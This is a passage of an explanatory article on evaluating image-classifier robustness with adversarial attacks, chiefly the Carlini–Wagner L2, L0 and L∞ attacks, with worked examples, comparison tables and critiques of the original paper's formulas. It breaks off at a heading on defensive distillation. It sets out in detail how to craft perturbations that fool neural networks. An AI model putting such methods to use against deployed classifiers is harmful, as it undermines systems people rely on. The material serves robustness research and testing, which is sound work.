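# Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with the Carlini–Wagner Attack: Attack Strength, Defended Networks and Meaningful Image Changes

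## What does attacking a classifier tell us about its robustness?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "7" for a scanned digit. Most modern ones are neural networks, which learn their weights (the adjustable numbers inside them) from labelled examples. In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice can make a network return the wrong label, and that a fairly simple calculation finds such changes. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Here the term means an input altered so that a classifier gets it wrong although its correct label has not changed. A classifier is robust to the extent that small changes to its input do not change its answer.

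Researchers mostly test a classifier's robustness by attacking it. They run an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples against a trained network, then report how often it succeeded or how large a change to the input it needed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented one of the best-known of these algorithms. The conclusions such a test can support depend on what the attacker knows, how researchers measure the change, and how well the algorithm searches.

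### From pixels to a label

A greyscale image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, here between 0 for black and 1 for white. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. Three datasets recur in this literature: MNIST (handwritten digits of 784 pixels), CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). For an image x, the network computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written Z(x). A final step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

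F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier returns the class with the largest value. The softmax never changes which class that is, but it affects how much the output changes when a pixel changes, and most attacks depend on this sensitivity.

A targeted attack tries to make the network predict one chosen wrong class, for example to read a 7 as a 6, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Some wrong classes are easier to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report targeted results for the easiest wrong class, for one drawn at random and for the hardest.

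The attacks in this section are white-box attacks: the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients, which show how a tiny change in each pixel would affect any score. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defends this assumption with the rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Robustness against an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness against one with less, but not vice versa. Secrecy also protects a network less than it seems to, because an adversarial example made on one network can also fool another. This is called transfer, and Szegedy and colleagues observed it even between networks trained on separate halves of the MNIST training data.

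### The size of a change

The difference between the altered image and the original is the perturbation, δ. A norm measures its size. L0 counts the changed pixels, L1 adds up the absolute changes, L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares), and L∞ is the largest single change. Take an image of four pixels with values 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, and two ways of altering it:

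| Change to each pixel | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3, 0, −0.4, 0 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| +0.2, +0.2, −0.2, +0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The upper perturbation is smaller in L0 and L1, while the lower one is smaller in L2 and L∞. Saying that a network withstands "small" changes is therefore meaningless unless we specify the norm. None of the four norms matches human vision exactly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. Researchers use them because they are easy to compute and a sufficiently small change in any of them should not change the correct label.

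### Upper and lower bounds

For a given network, image and norm, let d be the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. An attack that finds a working perturbation of size 1.5 proves that d is at most 1.5, and anyone can check this by running the altered image through the network. If the attack finds nothing, d may be large, or the attack may have missed a small perturbation that works. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on robustness. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound. For example, it could show that no perturbation smaller than 0.3 changes the label, so d is at least 0.3. Carlini and Wagner also describe the choice as one between upper and lower bounds, and add that proofs, while sound, are much harder to carry out.

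Computing d directly is usually infeasible. The function that a network computes has many dips and ridges, so an algorithm that moves downhill can stop at a poor solution without any sign that a better one exists. Random sampling does not help much either. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, as in an example from Carlini and colleagues, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. In earlier work on MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly, while adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero.

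The two kinds of bound correspond to two kinds of defence. In adversarial training, a network learns from adversarial examples generated during training, and the evidence that this worked normally comes from attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the network's answer. Carlini and colleagues point out that this proof generally covers only a specific set of images, so it doesn't establish what happens on others.

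### The attacks that came before

There are two ways to set up the search. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify the input, and its result is a distance. A fixed-budget attack searches for any misclassification within a perturbation budget ε, the largest perturbation the test allows in a stated norm.

Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-norm problem for a chosen wrong class t. The requirement that the network return t is awkward for an optimisation algorithm, because a label jumps from one value to another and offers no slope to follow. They put a smooth penalty in its place. In Carlini and Wagner's restatement, the attack minimises

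c · ‖δ‖² + loss(x + δ, t)

while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The norm here is L2, and the loss is usually the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to t. The constant c sets the exchange rate between the two terms. If it is too large, the search stays close to the original and never reaches class t; if it is too small, the search gets there with a needlessly large change. The attack tries several values of c and keeps the closest success. It carries the name box-constrained L-BFGS, after a standard optimisation routine and the "box" of permitted pixel values. Carlini and Wagner kept this general form and replaced the loss, among other things.

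Speed was the attraction of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It is a fixed-budget attack in L∞ and needs a single gradient calculation:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

Here y is the correct label, and each pixel moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. A targeted attack replaces y with the target label t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) presents the two versions side by side.

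FGSM is based on the idea that networks behave almost linearly over short distances. In a linear model, each pixel has a weight, and the score is the weighted sum of the pixels. If each of n pixels moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, an average size of 0.1 and an ε of 0.1, the score rises by 7.84, even though no pixel moves by more than 0.1.

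At an ε of 0.25 on MNIST, one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. After adversarial training on FGSM examples, the error fell to 17.9%. This second figure was measured with FGSM, the same one-step attack used to generate the training examples, so it is only a lower bound on the error rate under the best possible attack at this ε. It doesn't show how much higher that rate might be.

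In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) replaced the single step of FGSM with many small ones. The iterative version starts at the original image, moves each pixel by a small amount α according to the sign of the gradient, clips the result so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε, and repeats from the new point. Because it recomputes the gradient at each step, it can change direction as the loss curves, whereas FGSM moves in one straight line. Projected gradient descent, the form more common in later work, is nearly identical but starts from a random point.

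DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), an untargeted minimum-norm attack, also exploits near-linearity. The paper begins with a linear classifier for two classes, f(x) = w · x + b, where the sign of f decides the class. The boundary is flat, so the shortest way across is the perpendicular, of length |f(x)| / ‖w‖. If w is (3, 4) and f(x) is 10, the distance is 10 / 5 = 2. A real network has curved boundaries, so the attack replaces them with their linear approximations at the current point, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. It also enlarges the total change by 2% to get clear of the boundary. In the paper's experiments, this took fewer than three rounds. *DeepFool* claims only that the result seems close to the true minimum.

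*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes the remaining attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It works in L0, so it changes few pixels but may change them a great deal. For each pair of pixels it computes α, the effect on the target class's score, and β, the summed effect on all the other scores. Among the pairs with α positive and β negative, it picks the one with the largest value of −α · β and changes those two pixels. It repeats this until the network returns the target class or the number of changed pixels passes a limit. On an MNIST network it reached the chosen class 97% of the time and altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784. Carlini and Wagner treat computing α and β from the logits (JSMA-Z) and from the softmax outputs (JSMA-F) as separate attacks, because a defence can affect them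 differently. Neither scales well to ImageNet, where the search over pairs would take about 2³⁶ operations per step.

### Two meanings of a strong attack

Attack strength here means how close an attack comes to finding the smallest perturbation that fools the network. Someone who asks how strong an attack has to be to fool a network may instead be asking about the perturbation budget, which is the size of the change and is chosen by the tester.

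Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran three attacks on the same MNIST network and measured the average L2 size of the perturbation relative to the size of the image. The average was 0.20 for DeepFool, 0.25 for L-BFGS and 1.0 for FGSM. Because the network was the same each time, the fivefold spread comes entirely from how the attacks search for perturbations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, since they used one ε for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, FGSM's perturbations were about 25 times as large as DeepFool's.

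A weak attack can also give a misleading comparison between networks. The same paper retrained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and tracked its robustness with both attacks. FGSM showed a much larger improvement from retraining than DeepFool did, and it did not show a loss of robustness after the first round.

For a given attack budget, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack at that budget. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives the robustness curve. Suppose a minimum-norm attack on five images returns distances of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.4 and 2.0, where the zero is for an image that the network already gets wrong. Robust accuracy is then 80% at a budget of 0, 40% at a budget of 1 and 0% at a budget of 2. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve, while a fixed-budget attack needs a new run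 for each budget, or a search over budgets for each image. Either way, the measured curve is an upper bound on the true one, because a better search can only lower it.

Kurakin and colleagues published an early set of such curves for the Inception v3 network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with L∞ budgets from 2 to 128 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. FGSM halved the accuracy at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to 32 and fell to almost zero at 128, by which point the noise had made the images unrecognisable to people too, so they no longer count as adversarial examples. The iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM at budgets below 48, but larger budgets did not lower it further. This plateau must come from the attack rather than the network. A budget of 128 is about half the pixel range, which, as Carlini and colleagues note, is enough to turn any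 image flat grey, and no classifier can do better than guess on a flat grey image.

Some papers report a success rate without limiting how much the attack can change the image. Even a rate of 100% then means very little, because an attacker could replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of an 8. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison on MNIST, their L0 attack and JSMA-Z both succeeded on every image when aiming for the easiest wrong class, but theirs changed 8.5 pixels on average and JSMA-Z changed 20. Both also succeeded on every image when the wrong class was chosen at random, with averages of 16 and 56 pixels.

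If an attack has no limit on perturbation size, a success rate below 100% points to a fault in the search. FGSM reached a randomly chosen target class on only 42% of the MNIST images, even when ε could take any value. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask anyone who runs an attack without a limit to report the mean or median distance to the adversarial examples, or to set a threshold in advance and count everything beyond it as a failure.

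## How does the Carlini and Wagner attack work?

Carlini and Wagner built three targeted, gradient-based minimum-norm attacks, one each for the L2, L0 and L∞ norms. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack as a subroutine, so it helps to understand the L2 attack first. Their paper appeared in August 2016 and was finalized in March 2017, and its results cover the networks and other attacks of those years.

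### From a constraint to a penalty

For an image x and a target class t, the attack tries to solve this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that C(x + δ) = t and every pixel of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

C is the label that the classifier returns. As in L-BFGS, a penalty takes the place of the condition on the label. Carlini and Wagner's penalty is a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the network returns t, and they add it to the quantity they minimise:

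minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel between 0 and 1

The constant c multiplies the penalty here, whereas in L-BFGS it multiplied the distance, so a large c now favours the target class. According to Carlini and Wagner, there is always some c for which the new problem has the same solution as the old one.

Their choice of f uses the logits:

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

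The first term is the margin by which the best rival class leads the target. Suppose the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the target is the third class. The margin is 5 − 1 = 4. If the search raises only the third logit, to 6, the margin becomes −1 and the network returns the target. With κ at 0, f then stays at 0 and the search only has the distance left to reduce. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* names this as the benefit over cross-entropy. In the formula, the loss is the only difference from L-BFGS. The attack also uses a different optimiser and a different way of keeping pixels valid, although the same review calls the loss the only difference.

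κ sets how confidently the network must misclassify the image. With κ at 2, f keeps falling until the target class leads every other class by 2. Carlini and Wagner leave κ at 0 when they measure distances, and raise it only to make examples that transfer to other networks. For untargeted attacks, the software library *Torchattacks* instead uses the correct class's lead over its best rival, again with a lower limit of −κ (*Torchattacks*, 2020).

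### Keeping the pixels valid

A pixel value of 1.2 or −0.1 does not exist, and most optimisers know nothing of such limits. Carlini and Wagner tried three remedies.

Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary gradient descent step and then clips every pixel back into the range from 0 to 1. This can work poorly with optimisers that use momentum, where each step depends partly on earlier ones, because clipping changes the image without adjusting the momentum.

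Clipped gradient descent lets pixel values go out of range and clips them only inside f. Values of 1.2 and 1.3 both count as 1, so the derivative of f with respect to such a pixel is zero, and the search can get stuck even if a darker pixel would be better.

For the L2 attack they chose a change of variables. Each pixel gets a new variable wᵢ, with

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side stays between 0 and 1 whatever the value of wᵢ. A wᵢ of 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, a wᵢ of 2 gives 0.982, and a wᵢ of −2 gives 0.018. The curve flattens towards both ends, but its slope never becomes exactly zero, so a pixel that has gone nearly white can still come back. The complete L2 attack is then a search over w with no constraints at all:

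minimise ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

A pixel of exactly 0 or 1 corresponds to an infinite w, which is a practical problem because MNIST digits consist largely of such pixels. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by scaling with a number slightly above ½. The version in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents another attack library, shrinks the rescaled pixel values by a constant factor before inverting the tanh.

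### Running the search

The attack uses the Adam optimiser, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each variable according to its recent gradients. Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, which found equally good solutions but took much longer. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 steps, though Carlini and Wagner let it run for 10,000.

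The attack also needs a value for c. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded but found more distant examples. A large c makes the first steps greedy, meaning they reduce f as fast as possible regardless of distance. Carlini and Wagner settled on using the smallest c that works. The resulting distance was within 5% of that given by the best possible c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

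A modified binary search finds this value of c. The program raises c while the attack fails. Once it has one value that fails and one that works, it tries values between them. In the pseudo-code of *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, the program saves a new image only if it reaches the target and is closer to the original than the best one so far, so a run with a poor c cannot replace a better earlier result.

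Searching for c is slow because each value requires a full run of the optimiser, and some libraries let the user skip the search. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) recommends fixing c to speed up the attack. *Torchattacks* treats c as a setting and states that a larger c produces a stronger adversarial example. "Stronger" can hardly mean closer to the original image, given what Carlini and Wagner measured for values above 1. A test with a fixed c is weaker than the one in their paper because the attack fails on some images that have close adversarial examples if c is too low, and the measured distance to those examples is too large if c is too high.

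The attack starts gradient descent from several random points near the original image x to lower the risk of stopping at a poor solution. It draws these points from a ball around x whose radius is the distance from x to the closest adversarial example found so far. In the early version of the paper, Carlini and Wagner report that these restarts made the L2 perturbations 12% smaller on average.

The last step rounds each pixel to the nearest whole level from 0 to 255, because stored images use whole levels while the search treats pixels as continuous. Rounding makes the result slightly worse. Where necessary, the attack repairs the damage by changing one pixel value at a time, and this repair never failed. Earlier attacks could mostly ignore rounding because they made larger changes, such as an FGSM step of 0.1, which is about 25 levels. A rounding error of half a level matters much more when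 the perturbation is 0.004, which is a single level. The success rates in the paper count only images that still fool the network after rounding.

### A two-pixel example

Take an image with two pixels, x = (0.5, 0.5), and a network whose margin is 1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂. The target class trails by 1 at the original image. Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 reduces its deficit by 0.3, and brightening the second by 0.1 reduces it by 0.4. With κ at 0, the attack minimises

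δ₁² + δ₂² + c · max(1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, 0)

While the margin is positive, the derivatives are 2δ₁ − 3c and 2δ₂ − 4c. Both are zero at δ = (1.5c, 2c), where the margin is 1 − 4.5c − 8c = 1 − 12.5c. If c is below 0.08, the margin is still positive there, so the minimum is at an image that does not fool the network. With c = 0.04, the attack ends at (0.06, 0.08), halfway to the boundary.

At c = 0.08 the minimum reaches (0.12, 0.16), where the margin is 1 − 0.36 − 0.64 = 0 and the perturbation has length √(0.0144 + 0.0256) = 0.2. A margin of exactly 0 is a tie, so a real attack has to go slightly further. Raising c beyond 0.08 does not move the minimum, because past the boundary f is flat and the distance term pulls the image back, while short of the boundary the penalty outweighs the distance. A length of 0.2 is also the true smallest perturbation, since the perpendicular distance to this boundary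 is 1 / √(3² + 4²) = 0.2.

Every c from 0.08 upwards has the same minimum, but a large c can make gradient descent overshoot it. With plain gradient descent on the pixels and a step size of 0.01, the first step is 0.01 · c · (3, 4). Its length is 0.005 for c = 0.1 and 0.5 for c = 10, and the latter is two and a half times the distance to the boundary. In this example, the distance term then pulls the image back along the same straight line, so the search recovers. The boundaries of a real network are curved, so a long first step can leave the search near a part of the boundary that is much farther from the original image.

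With κ at 1, the target has to lead by 1 rather than tie, so 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ has to reach 2. The smallest change that achieves this is (0.24, 0.32). The distance doubles to 0.4, and the smallest c that works doubles to 0.16.

### Seven candidates for f

The margin on logits was one of seven functions that Carlini and Wagner compared. They tested each function with each of the three ways of keeping pixels valid on 1,000 random MNIST instances. Each run tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 Adam steps for each. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) reports the following mean L2 distances for a randomly chosen target class, with the success rate in brackets wherever it was below 100%.

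| Function | Change of variables | Clipped descent | Projected descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy | 4.35 | 5.21 | 4.11 |
| f2: margin on probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f3: smoothed version of f2 | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f4: shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| f5: logarithm of a probability | 3.58 | 4.20 | 3.47 |
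| f6: margin on logits | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| f7: smoothed version of f6 | 3.53 | 4.14 | 3.43 |

The mean distances cover only successful attacks, so f2's 3.22 is misleading next to f6's 3.47, because f2 failed on 56% of the instances. Of the four functions that always succeeded, f6 had the smallest mean distance under all three methods, with f7 just behind. The evidence for the tanh change of variables is weaker, since projected descent did slightly better with f6, both here and for the hardest target class (5.89 against 6.03). Only clipped descent was clearly worse. The table is useful for ranking the functions, but it does not measure how robust an MNIST network is, since the finished L2 attack reached a mean of 1.76 for a random target.

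Two of the paper's formulas for these functions cannot be right as printed. Each f should be zero or negative exactly when the network returns t. The printed f1 is 1 − loss(x′, t), where the loss is −log F(x′)ₜ. This number falls as the target becomes less likely, so minimising it moves the search away from the target. The printed f5 is −log(2F(x′)ₜ − 2). A probability is never above 1, so the expression inside the logarithm is never positive and f5 is always undefined. f4 has a milder problem, because it requires t to have a probability of at least 0.5. That is enough for the network to return t but not necessary, since with ten classes t can also win with 0.3. Carlini has since given the list to language models in *Initial Query*, a test on his website, and asked them which equations are incorrect.

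The two errors probably arose when Carlini and Wagner rewrote the functions for a target class. The early version of the paper states them for untargeted attacks, and both functions make sense there. The early f1 is 1 minus the loss on the *correct* class, and an untargeted attack should increase that loss. The early f5 is −log(2 − 2F(x′)ₛ), where s is the correct class.

The natural repairs of f1 and f5 cannot both be the functions used in the experiment. Reversing the sign of f1 gives −log F(x′)ₜ plus a constant, and so does repairing f5 as −log(2F(x′)ₜ). A constant does not change the gradient, so the two repaired functions should perform alike, but their results in the table are 4.35 and 3.58.

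### Why cross-entropy does badly

Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven functions and point out that earlier work recommended it most often. Their table does not really support calling it the worst. Cross-entropy, labelled f1, succeeded every time and ended up about 25% farther from the original image than f6, whereas f2, f3 and f4 often failed. The early version of the paper supports the claim better, because cross-entropy had the largest mean distance of the seven there, at 2.03 against 1.11 for f6 with the change of variables.

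The explanation also changed between versions. The early version's explanation is that cross-entropy has no cut-off, so after the label has changed, the search can still lower the loss by moving farther from the original. It ends up at adversarial examples that are very confident but very distant. For a network with only two classes, the cross-entropy for the target is log(1 + e^margin). In the two-pixel example, this loss leads to the same perturbation as before, of length 0.2, when c is 0.16. When c is 1.6, the length grows to 0.56, while the margin function gives 0.2 for both values. An attack that uses cross-entropy therefore depends much more on finding the right c.

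The final version has a different explanation, based on how the gradient changes between the original image and the adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line between the two for the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. The target's logit rose almost linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9, so the target's probability must follow an S-curve, flat at first and steep later. If the target's logit starts 14 below the top one, its probability is about 0.8 millionths. Raising the logit by 1 then adds only 1.4 millionths to the probability, but reduces the logit margin by 1.

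A function such as f4, which uses the probability itself, therefore has almost no gradient at the start. Carlini and Wagner report that its gradient averages 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, at the original image and ½ at the closest adversarial example. For the search to progress at the start, c has to be around a million. When they allowed values from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average c for f4 was 10⁶. But near the boundary, where the gradient is half a million times larger, the same c makes the penalty overwhelm the distance, and the search becomes greedy. The margin on logits has a roughly constant slope, so it avoids the problem that no single c suits the whole path.

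This account is convincing for f4, but Carlini and Wagner also apply it to f1, where it does not fit. The derivative of −log F(x′)ₜ with respect to the target's logit is F(x′)ₜ − 1. At the start, when the target's probability is tiny, this derivative is close to −1, so it has not vanished. For ordinary cross-entropy, the missing cut-off is the better explanation.

### The L0 attack

In L0, a pixel that changes by 0.001 counts as much as one that changes by 1. Nudging a changed pixel therefore leaves the count as it was, and gradient descent gets no hint about which pixels it could do without. The L0 attack works by elimination instead:

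1. Run the L2 attack with every pixel free to change, which gives a perturbation δ.
2. Compute the gradient g of f at the altered image. The product gᵢ · δᵢ estimates how much pixel i helped: gᵢ is the effect on f per unit of change, and δᵢ is the amount of change.
3. Freeze the pixel that helped least at its original value.
4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, and repeat until it fails. The last success is the result.

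The third step is meant to freeze the least useful pixel, the one whose product gᵢ · δᵢ is smallest in absolute value. The paper's formula omits the absolute value, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear. The product is negative for a pixel that lowers f, so the formula taken literally would choose the most useful pixel. Carlini and Wagner also tried a simpler rule based only on how much each pixel changed, but it left 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

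In the two-pixel example, the L2 attack returns the change (0.12, 0.16). The first pixel contributes 3 · 0.12 = 0.36 to the fall in the margin and the second contributes 4 · 0.16 = 0.64, so the attack freezes the first. It can still succeed by raising the second pixel from 0.5 to 0.75. If it freezes that pixel too, it fails because nothing can change, so the final result changes one pixel. This reduces the L0 size from 2 to 1 but increases the L2 length from 0.2 to 0.25.

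JSMA adds pixels instead of removing them. In the early version of the paper, Carlini and Wagner argue that elimination relies on better information, because it is easier to see which pixels turned out to be useless than to guess which ones will become useful. Elimination is still greedy. It never unfreezes a pixel, so it can end with a set it cannot shrink even though a different, smaller set would work.

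Each round also needs a value of c that works. The attack starts with a very low value, such as 10⁻⁴, doubles it after each failure, and stops if it exceeds a limit such as 10¹⁰. To save time, each round starts from the previous round's solution rather than from the original image, since freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution very little. This makes the L0 attack about as fast as the L2 attack with a single starting point on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the L0 attack is much slower on ImageNet.

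### The L∞ attack

The L∞ norm has a gradient almost everywhere, but it is of little use because the norm depends only on the largest change. Carlini and Wagner first tried to minimise c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞ directly and got very poor results. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less. The norm's gradient reduces the first change but doesn't limit the second, which the f term may increase. After the step, the second change is the largest and the first can grow again. The search alternates between the two and makes hardly any progress.

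Their solution is to penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The penalty counts every change above the threshold τ, so reducing one large change no longer leaves another free to grow. It must use |δᵢ| instead of the δᵢ in the printed formula, which would let the attack darken a pixel by any amount without a penalty. The threshold starts at 1. If the search finds a solution in which every change is below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and searches again from that solution. Otherwise it stops. The attack chooses c by doubling, as in the L0 attack.

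In the two-pixel example, the best L∞ perturbation raises both pixels by the same amount. Raising both by one unit lowers the margin by 3 + 4 = 7, so the smallest change that works is 1/7, or about 0.143. After 18 reductions, τ is about 0.150 and a solution still exists. After the next reduction, τ is about 0.135 and the margin cannot fall below 1 − 7 · 0.135 = 0.055, so the attack stops with a largest change between 0.143 and 0.150. Even if the search finds a solution whenever one exists, reducing τ by 10% at a time can leave the result up to 11% above the minimum.

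### Distances on undefended networks

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images. For ImageNet, they used the Inception v3 network and 1,000 images that it classified correctly. They approximated the easiest and hardest targets there by trying 100 of the 1,000 classes. The table gives mean distances for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, again with success rates below 100% in brackets.

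| Norm and attack | CIFAR-10: easiest target | CIFAR-10: random | CIFAR-10: hardest | ImageNet: easiest target | ImageNet: random | ImageNet: hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: Carlini–Wagner | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| L0: JSMA-Z | 20 | 58 | 150 | too costly | too costly | too costly |
| L0: JSMA-F | 25 | 110 | 240 | too costly | too costly | too costly |
| L2: Carlini–Wagner | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
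| L2: DeepFool | 0.85 | – | – | 0.91 | – | – |
| L∞: Carlini–Wagner | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| L∞: FGSM | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) | 0.004 | 0.064 (2%) | none found |
| L∞: iterative gradient sign | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |

On MNIST, the L2 attack needed a distortion of 1.36 for the easiest target class and 2.60 for the hardest. DeepFool needed 2.11 for the easiest class, the only one it has results for because it is untargeted. The L∞ attack needed 0.13 for the easiest class, 0.16 for a random class and 0.23 for the hardest, compared with 0.14, 0.19 and 0.26 for the iterative method.

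The mean distances for the easiest class on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are somewhat too low for every attack because Carlini and Wagner did not remove the images that the network already got wrong, which count as a distance of 0.

Carlini and Wagner's three attacks succeeded on every image in all of these tests. Their L0 and L2 attacks also found closer adversarial examples than the best earlier attacks on all three datasets. Carlini and Wagner claim the same for L∞, but with the easiest target on CIFAR-10, their attack needed a change of 0.0092, 18% more than the 0.0078 of the iterative gradient sign method. The steps of τ could account for at most 11%, so on some images the search must also have missed closer solutions. On ImageNet, all three L∞ attacks had the same mean of 0.004 for the easiest target. Elsewhere in the paper, Carlini and Wagner describe their L∞ attack only as comparable in quality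 to earlier work, with a higher success rate. The results for harder targets support this. For the hardest ImageNet class, the iterative method needed a change three times as large and still failed on 2% of the images.

According to the paper, the L0 and L2 attacks find perturbations 2 to 10 times smaller than earlier attacks do. But in the final version's results, the ratio runs from about 1.6 (L2 on MNIST) to just over 6 (L0 on CIFAR-10 with the hardest target). The tenfold figure matches a comparison in the paper's early version, where Carlini and Wagner's own implementation of L-BFGS needed a mean L2 distance of 3.13 on CIFAR-10 and the new attack needed 0.31.

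On ImageNet, the L∞ attack cannot produce every label on every image by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, although this has been claimed. Flipping that bit changes a pixel by one level out of 255, or 0.0039. This matches the mean distortion of 0.004 for the easiest target, but the means for a random target and the hardest target are about 1.5 and 2.6 levels. Changes of two or three levels are still far too small to see.

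Distances on different datasets are hard to compare. Reaching a random target takes 410 changed pixels on ImageNet and 16 on MNIST, but an ImageNet picture has 114 times as many pixels, so the attack changes about 0.5% of the ImageNet picture and 2% of the MNIST digit. Most L2 changes to MNIST digits are impossible to see, while the L0 changes are noticeable. Turning a 7 into a 6 was among the hardest cases for all three attacks.

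The quality of an attack can affect whether a network appears to have learned what digits look like. Papernot and colleagues started from a black image and used JSMA to turn it into each of the ten digits, and the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 were clearly recognisable. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attacks, none of the digits were recognisable, because much smaller changes were enough to produce each classification. The network also classified the untouched black image as a 1 and an all-white image as an 8.

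### What the attack costs

The comparison of the seven functions used 20 values of c with 10,000 steps for each, so a single image and target took up to 200,000 gradient steps, compared with one for FGSM. Carlini and Wagner published their code, which *Robust Neural Network Attacks* offers under an open licence. One public copy of the L2 program by Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, is set to 9 values of c with 10,000 steps each.

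Carlini and Wagner do not give exact running times because they had optimised only some of the attacks for graphics processors. Their L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than their improved version of JSMA. Their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, and about 10 times slower than the iterative gradient sign method. No attack took more than a few minutes per image. That is fast enough for an attacker with one image to alter, but may be too slow for someone who wants to test a network on thousands of images.

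The amount of computation required soon affected how thoroughly others tested their defences. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) ran the L∞ attack on only 100 test images, ten from each class, for this reason. The paper replaced the falling threshold with a fixed grid, which for MNIST had 8 values of c and 30 values of τ, with up to 2,000 steps for each pair, or up to 480,000 steps per digit. It also reported having to divide Adam's step size by c to generate adversarial examples successfully, which fits the earlier observation that a large c makes the first steps too greedy.

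Adversarial training is even more demanding because it needs new adversarial examples throughout training. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduces a faster method. The paper describes Carlini and Wagner's attack as the state of the art for small L2 perturbations, but as impractical for training because it takes so many steps.

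## Why did defensive distillation resist earlier attacks and fail against this one?

Carlini and Wagner tested their attacks on defensive distillation, a training method that seemed to make adversarial examples almost impossible to find. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that the method cut JSMA's success rate on MNIST from about 95% to less than 0.5%.

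### Training at one temperature and testing at another

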